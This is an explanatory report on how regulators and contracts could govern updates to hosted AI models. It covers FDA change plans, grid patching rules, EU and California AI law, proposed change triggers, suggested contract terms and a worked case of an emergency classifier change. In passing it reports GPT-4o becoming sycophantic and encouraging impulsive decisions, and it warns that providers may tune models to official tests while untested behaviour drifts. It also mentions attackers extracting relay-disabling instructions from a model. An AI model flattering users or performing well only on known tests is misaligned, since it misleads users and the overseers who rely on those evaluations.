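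Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in chest X-rays. The first part of its plan lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software each year on images from new scanners. The second part describes the data and tests the company will use and the scores the software must reach. The third assesses what could go wrong and how the tests would reveal it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise to improve the software would not be enough.

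Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without another review, provided it follows the agreed method and the software passes its tests. If the software fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out. Significant changes outside the plan probably need a new review first. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

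The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose the X-ray software originally finds 95% of tumors and the rules let each update lose up to one percentage point. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before it, five updates could lower detection to 90% without failing a test. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline at the second update. Deployers of hosted models should likewise keep their first set of test results, even after accepting many updates.

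The FDA therefore decides which changes are acceptable, and the manufacturer decides when to make them. The hospital should receive information about each change and the software's current performance, but it cannot veto the change.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could get plans authorized, but could not identify why others didn't use them. This may be partly because the plans are optional, as officials stressed in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Even when a device has a plan, a hospital can miss a change made under it. About three-quarters of the 43 plans described how the manufacturer would notify users, and only 30%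 of those included writing to them directly. The most common method was to change the labeling or instructions.

A manufacturer that built a device on a hosted model would have trouble keeping to such a plan. It could promise the FDA that it would test every change before release, but the model's provider might change the safety classifier overnight. The manufacturer would need either a delivered model or a contract that let it hold back the change.

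### Electricity: the utility decides, but has a deadline

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Under NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a utility must check at least every 35 days for new security patches for its more important grid systems and decide whether each one applies. Within 35 days of that decision, it must install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way. It must meet the dates in the plan unless a senior manager approves an extension.

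The utility could therefore have about 70 days to install a patch released just after an evaluation, or to write a plan. It decides when the change takes effect, but it can't ignore the patch. Texas RE, which monitors compliance in most of Texas, presents the rule in *Security Patch Management* as part of its 2026 focus on supply-chain security.

Another part of the standard is closer to the problem of safety classifiers. Antivirus programs recognize attacks from lists of signatures, which their makers update often. NERC requires utilities to have a process for testing and installing these updates. It doesn't set a deadline, so a utility can test an update briefly and install it the same day. CrowdStrike's customers couldn't test the content file that crashed their computers in 2024 before it was installed. This rule wouldn't ordinarily cover a model's safety classifier, which isn't an antivirus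 program, but a short test before installation would be useful for both.

A companion standard, CIP-010, covers changes in general. The utility records a baseline for each covered system, including its software versions and installed patches, and must authorize any change to it. For the most important systems, it must also test changes beforehand where technically feasible. In March 2026, the commission approved new versions of 11 standards, including these two, to accommodate virtual machines, according to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Virtual machines are software copies of a computer that engineers can create, move and delete within minutes. A fixed baseline suits them poorly, and the new CIP-010 allows other ways of managing change. The new versions become mandatory in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards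 and Definitions* (2026). Until then, the old versions apply unless a utility notifies the regional body that oversees it that it will adopt the new ones early, on one of three dates beginning in late November 2026.

FERC was uneasy that the new standards let a utility choose an equally effective safeguard if it can show that a system is incapable of doing what a rule requires. NERC gave the example of a "black box" device with few settings, a description that also fits a hosted model. Under the old rules, a utility needed approval for many such exceptions. FERC accepted the end of that requirement, but told NERC to set criteria, make utilities report each use of the exception, and send FERC yearly totals without publicly identifying any utility. An AI contract can treat emergencies similarly, by letting the provider act first under agreed criteria and report afterward.

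Utilities can't pass their legal responsibility to a supplier. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that utilities must prove compliance even when a supplier does the work, and that failing to prove it often counts as a violation. During an audit, a utility may need documents from a supplier overnight, or need one of the supplier's engineers to explain how a safeguard works. It may not get either unless its contract requires them.

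### Finance: the supplier decides, and the bank can leave

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. A bank remains responsible for work it gives to a technology supplier. If the work supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier. It must also require the supplier to keep serving the bank for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. Internet Policy Review notes that such a transfer may require encryption keys, licenses and staff as well as data, so a bank that has only practiced exporting its data hasn't fully tested its exit plan.

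British regulators also expect banks to plan for leaving an important supplier, including when the supplier fails suddenly. Under rules in force since January 2025, the regulators can supervise suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. A designated supplier must have a systematic way of managing changes to its services.

Neither set of rules gives a bank a general right to postpone an update. The supplier decides when the change takes effect unless the contract says otherwise, and the bank's main remedy is to leave. The risk of losing a customer gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but a bank that needs nine months to leave can't do so quickly enough to escape a faulty update to its fraud-detection model. An exit plan therefore protects a bank better against repeated bad changes than against a single one.

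### What AI law requires after a model's release

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity or water. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the original assessment covered don't count as substantial modifications, which is similar to the FDA's approach.

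These rules can apply to any part of a high-risk system, including its prompt and its safety classifier. But the company that puts the system on the market usually has to reassess it, and that company may have built it on someone else's model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the first one needs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a deployer should check when they take effect for its kind of system before relying on them.

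The rules for general-purpose models apply more directly to the model's provider, but they are vaguer about changes. Abraham and Bucknall observe that AI rules use phrases such as "material change" and "relevant changes" without tying them to clear measures of behavior. The Commission's guidelines do set a numerical threshold for companies that further train somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties for the modified version if it uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. A new system prompt requires no training, so a provider could transform the answers a hospital gets without approaching a limit based on training computation.

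The EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Signatories must keep their documentation up to date. Those with the most powerful models must also revise their risk reports if a change, such as new tools or more computing per answer, undermines their reasons for considering the model safe enough. But these reports go to the Commission's AI Office and concern severe, large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a hospital whose patient summaries got slightly worse would probably learn nothing from them.

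California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, and it lets developers publish the report on the day of release, which leaves deployers no time to test. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but that term covers only events such as a catastrophe or a dangerous loss of control. A routing fault that corrupted a few thousand answers would not ordinarily qualify.

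Both the EU's model rules and SB 53 therefore leave out most everyday changes to system prompts, retrieval, routing and classifiers. They also do little about differences between a chatbot and an API that use the same model name.

### Three kinds of trigger

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each of which would give the provider a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
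|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

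A tokenizer is the program that splits text into pieces for the model. After a capability trigger, regulators might reconsider who is legally responsible for the modified model.

Past incidents show why one trigger would not be enough. Anthropic changed a system prompt to tell Claude Code to keep its final answers short, which would have set off the component trigger on the first day. The retrained biology classifier of August 2026 would have set off the same trigger, and perhaps the capability trigger, because Fable 5 refused far fewer questions. But the compiler flaw that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 involved none of the listed components, and Anthropic didn't know about it at first. Only the drift trigger could have caught it, and only if someone was running the tests.

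The drift trigger also depends on what those tests contain. A set of factual questions, for example, might have shown little change when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that somebody has to choose which behaviors matter and how much drift is too much, and they offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They also expect providers to tune their models to the official tests while behavior the tests don't cover drifts. Changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders secret tests, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

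They expect providers to resist, since the triggers would add costs and expose them to more audits. Frequent disclosures could also burden deployers. If a provider changed one component every working day, a hospital would receive about 250 notices a year and might stop reading them. The component trigger would work best if software could sort the notices, so that a hospital that never sends images could ignore changes to image processing. Eight of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study keep a public changelog, but only two offer one that software can read, and only two flag changes relevant to safety.

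The proposal is most useful for hosted models, because a developer that publishes open weights can't report what thousands of other companies do to their copies. Abraham and Bucknall leave that problem to future work.

### Why an urgent safety repair can't wait for notice

The component trigger allows a provider to disclose a change after making it. Deployers would usually prefer to know beforehand, but advance notice of some repairs would do more harm than good.

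If OpenAI had owed its customers 30 days' notice before it changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery, ChatGPT would have kept encouraging users' impulsive decisions for another month. Notice can also help attackers. If a provider gave two weeks' notice before blocking a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, anyone who knew the method could use it until then, and others would know to look for it. Telling only trusted deployers would help little if there were thousands of them.

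The people in danger may also not be parties to the contract. An electricity company that agreed to wait for a repair would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone an attacker might harm with the same model. A deployer can reasonably decide how much risk to take with its own service, as in the earlier calculation about installing an update at once or testing it first, but not how much risk other people should bear.

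These arguments justify acting without notice only while the danger is urgent, and they don't excuse the provider from telling customers afterward. A provider could call almost any change a safety repair, including one that mainly saved it money, so the contract has to define an emergency narrowly. It should also make declaring an emergency inconvenient for the provider, by requiring a written report each time and letting the customer leave if there are too many.

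### Terms to ask for

Providers' standard documents leave them plenty of freedom. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's cloud documentation, under which an automatically updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model", and Anthropic's, under which aliases "update over time". A deployer can avoid these updates by pinning a snapshot, but pinning doesn't protect it from changes to the rules on acceptable use, because none of the nine providers ties those rules to a particular version. A provider could therefore forbid something that a hospital does with a pinned model without altering the model. OpenAI and Microsoft also allow themselves to retire models with less than their normal notice in some circumstances.

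A contract can limit these freedoms by setting a different notice period for each type of change. The periods below are a starting point for negotiation.

| Change | Notice | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or lower numerical precision | Only under a new identifier | Stay on the old version until its agreed end date |
| System prompt, default settings, search or tools | 30 days | Test the change and postpone it once, by 30 days |
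| Routine change to a router or safety classifier | 14 days | Test the change and report problems |
| Emergency safety repair | None, but a message within an hour | Use its manual procedure, then test |
| New limits on acceptable use | 90 days, unless the law requires less | Leave without penalty |
| Retirement | 180 days | Run the old and new models side by side |

The deployer has no right to postpone a classifier change, because people misusing the model could exploit that right. The notice period still gives an honest customer time to find requests that the new version would wrongly block.

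A frozen version needs a precise definition as well as an end date. If the contract just promises that "the model" will stay the same for 18 months, the provider may take this to mean only the weights. The deployer should list every component that must stay fixed and ask for a hash of each. It should also ask the provider to keep the previous version running for a few weeks after any permitted change.

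A right to test is less obvious but just as important. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that might deter independent tests. Cohere forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products, and someone could read these as covering some benchmarks. Hosts can have similar rules, as Together AI does in terms that forbid "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

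The figure of six combines an explicit ban with five clauses that are open to interpretation. An electricity company that checks whether a model still reads its maintenance reports correctly isn't building a competitor, so most of these clauses shouldn't affect it. They are more likely to worry a university that also trains models, or a company that wants to publish a comparison. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in 2025, it said it would still allow benchmarking and safety evaluations, which suggests that at least one provider distinguishes testing a model from copying it.

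Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbor for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The commercial-purpose condition could exclude a utility or private hospital that tests a model for its own business. A deployer in that position should get written permission to test as often as it likes, use outside testers and share the results with its regulator and other customers.

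The contract should also settle what the tests measure. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, suggests a simple statistic. The deployer keeps a fixed set of requests and records whether the system answers each one, declines to answer or passes it to a person. If *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome for request *x* before an update and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) the outcome afterward, the drift is the probability that they differ:

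*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

If 30 of 1,000 outcomes change, *D* is about 3%. The new outcomes may be better, but staff can see which 30 requests to examine. *D* doesn't count a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because the outcome is "answered" both times. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the answers and adding requests that differ from the old ones.

Before the deployer needs to leave, the provider should agree to return prompts, logs and any training examples in a usable format, and to keep serving the deployer at the old price while it moves. The contract can also specify who pays if a change causes an accident, which Morgan Lewis advises utilities to settle with their suppliers. A provider is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for a blackout, but even modest liability would give it a reason to test its updates on the deployer's kind of work.

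Many deployers have too little bargaining power to get all this. A small hospital will usually have to accept the standard terms, though it might get better ones by buying through a national health service or a group of hospitals. If it can get only one concession, prompt notice of changes is a good choice, because it is easy for the provider to give and tells the hospital when to run its tests. No contract can stop a provider from obeying its own government, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed.

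### An urgent classifier change at an electricity company

Suppose an electricity company uses a hosted model in its control room. The model reads alarms from substations, summarizes them and suggests what to check. It can't operate any equipment, and a human operator reviews every suggestion. The company's contract includes this clause:

> The provider may change a safety classifier without notice only if it reasonably believes that waiting would create a risk of serious harm. Within one hour, it will tell the customer which component it changed, when, and which subjects the change affects. Within five working days, it will explain the change in writing. Within 14 days, it will either restore the customer's normal use or let the customer leave without penalty, with 180 days of continued service.

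The provider might discover that attackers can get the model to explain how to disable protective relays, which disconnect a power line when they detect a fault. The clause allows the provider to act at once in this case, because people could use those instructions against any grid.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 p.m. | The provider confirms the attack |
| 2:20 p.m. | It tightens the classifier for all customers |
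| 2:31 p.m. | The company receives its first refusal, and its software passes the alarm to an operator |
| 3:05 p.m. | The provider's message arrives and starts the company's tests automatically |
| 6:00 p.m. | The company sends the provider a list of harmless requests that the classifier blocks |
| Wednesday, 4:00 p.m. | The provider offers a narrower classifier for testing |
| Thursday, 10:00 a.m. | The narrower classifier goes into use |
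| The following Tuesday | The company receives the written report |

The tests use 2,000 saved requests. The model answered all of them on Monday and now refuses 120, so *D* is 6%. Most of the 120 contain ordinary engineering phrases such as "trip the breaker", which means disconnecting a circuit. The narrower classifier refuses only 10 of the 2,000. Engineers also check a sample of the answers, because *D* doesn't measure whether they have become worse.

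On a normal day, the control room sends 50 requests an hour. If the classifier blocks 6% of them and an operator needs 10 minutes to handle each one by hand, the refusals add half an hour of work every hour, which the staff can probably absorb. In a storm, the company might send 400 requests an hour. The 24 refusals would then add four hours of work every hour, enough to require four more operators. The clause doesn't provide those operators, so the company has to keep enough trained people on call, and it should rehearse a storm with the model switched off.

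The company might ask the provider to exempt vetted grid operators from emergency blocks. This would prevent most of the refusals, but an attacker who stole an operator's password could then get the instructions the provider was trying to block. A safer exemption would cover only requests that come from the control room's own network and follow a fixed format, such as an alarm code with a list of recent readings.

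The 14-day limit doesn't force the provider to remove the new classifier, and removing it could reopen the route for attackers. If the provider can't narrow the classifier enough, the company can take about six months to leave, but it would have to work around the refusals in the meantime.

The words "reasonably believes" are also a weak point in the clause, because the provider knows far more about the attack than the company does and may refuse to share details that would help other attackers. The contract could name an independent assessor to read the full report in confidence and judge whether the emergency was genuine. This review would come too late to affect Tuesday's refusals, but a provider that expects it has less reason to call a routine change an emergency.
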